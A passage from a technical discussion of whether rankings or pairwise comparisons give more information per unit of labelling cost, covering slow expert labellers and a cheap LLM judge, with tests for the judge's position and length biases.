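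The control also has to be large enough to detect a saving. In the robot-arm experiment, rankings of five with the Plackett–Luce loss did 15 percentage points better than pairs on Door Close. The results varied so much between seeds that a test would need around 100 runs per method, instead of five, to detect a true difference of that size with 80 per cent power. For a reward model, it is usually cheaper to measure accuracy on held-out comparisons collected as separate pairs. With 1,000 of them, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points.

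A test of the break-even rule should compare the two schemes at equal information rather than equal numbers of queries. For nearly tied images, 728 pairs carry about as much information as 312 rankings of three, 190 of four or 134 of five. If those rankings perform clearly worse than the pairs, they probably contain errors that the rule doesn't account for.

### Slow expert labellers

Suppose three experts compare long answers to difficult questions, and a pair takes 419 seconds, as in the text-span study. Labelling time is the scarce resource because the project can pay for only 40 hours of their time, enough for about 344 pairs. The rule allows up to 27 minutes for a ranking of four.

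If the pilot finds that a ranking takes 18 minutes, the same budget covers 133 rankings. These are equivalent to about 510 pairs if the answers are nearly tied, a gain of 48 per cent. But if resampling shows 1.5 times the predicted variance, they are equivalent to only about 340 pairs and the gain disappears. Experts take breaks, and a few unusually long times can distort the pilot's averages. The text-span study excluded times far from the median for this reason.

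The experts can work on a whole day's rankings without waiting for the learner. At 18 minutes per ranking, three experts working eight hours finish about 80, so two daily batches are enough. Between the batches, the learner can update its estimates and choose more informative sets.

The rankings cover only 133 questions, compared with 344 for pairs. If the answers train a reward model that has to work on new questions, the narrower coverage could outweigh a gain of 48 per cent. The control should therefore compare the two schemes on questions that neither has used. If pairs do as well, the project should keep them, since they cover more questions and a single misreading affects them less.

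### A cheap model judge

A model judge can answer thousands of queries quickly, so the cost per call matters more than fatigue. *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) compared one ranking of 15 test cases with separate calls for all 105 pairs. The two methods agreed about equally well with a reference ranking.

| Method | Rank correlation | Calls | Time | Cost |
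|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 0.86 | 1 | 98 seconds | $0.02 |
| All pairs | 0.85 | 105 | 2,545 seconds | $0.47 |

The ranking took about four times as long as an average pair and cost about 4.5 times as much. The break-even limit for 15 items is 23.4, so the ranking was well within it. Under Plackett–Luce with near-ties, this limit suggests that the ranking would provide about five times as much information per dollar, not the 23 times suggested by the totals. If the judge's answers were consistent, a sorting algorithm would also reduce the ranking's advantage, because it would need at most 45 of the 105 pairs, at a cost of about $0.20.

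Someone who needs a quick answer might still prefer pairwise comparisons. The reported time suggests that the 105 calls ran one after another. If they could all run at once, they might finish in about 24 seconds, sooner than the single ranking.

The pilot matters more with a model than with people, because a cheap judge can repeat the same error many times. Position bias is the first thing to check. *OSCAR* (2026) estimates a judge's sensitivity, a multiplier on quality differences that makes preferences clearer as it increases. In a worked example, a judge had a true sensitivity of 1 and favoured one display position. Leaving position out of the fitted model reduced the estimate to 0.528. A learner using this estimate would plan for about 3.6 times as many close comparisons as an unbiased judge with a sensitivity of 1 requires.

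Leaving position out of the fit can also change which option wins. On MT-Bench, a test of chat models, claude-v1 ranked first without position, but GPT-4 ranked first once position was included, matching the ranking from human votes.

For rankings, the learner should show the same set in several orders and count how often each pair switches places in the ranking. Checking that every position wins equally often isn't enough, because Bito and colleagues found that evening out the positions did not necessarily make the pairwise preferences stable. Showing each set once forwards and once backwards puts each item ahead of every other item once. This cancels a simple bonus for coming first, though not every effect of order. Showing the set twice doubles the resources needed for the ranking of 15, to the equivalent of about nine pairs, which is still far below the limit of 23.4.

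Length bias needs a separate test. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examined fifteen judges and found a strong bias towards longer answers in cheap models but none in the most advanced ones. It also shows that comparison data alone cannot separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for a style of presentation. The learner can give the judge pairs in which one answer is a padded copy of the other, and check a sample of the judge's rankings against human preferences.

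If the judge passes these tests, short rankings, with the items shown in two orders, are a sensible starting point. The learner can then try longer rankings, as long as pairs don't switch places more often between the two orders. As a control, the learner should spend the same amount on pairwise comparisons, also shown in both orders, and score both schemes on the human sample. If both level off at the same accuracy, the judge's bias is probably the limit, and the money saved by ranking would be better spent on human labels.
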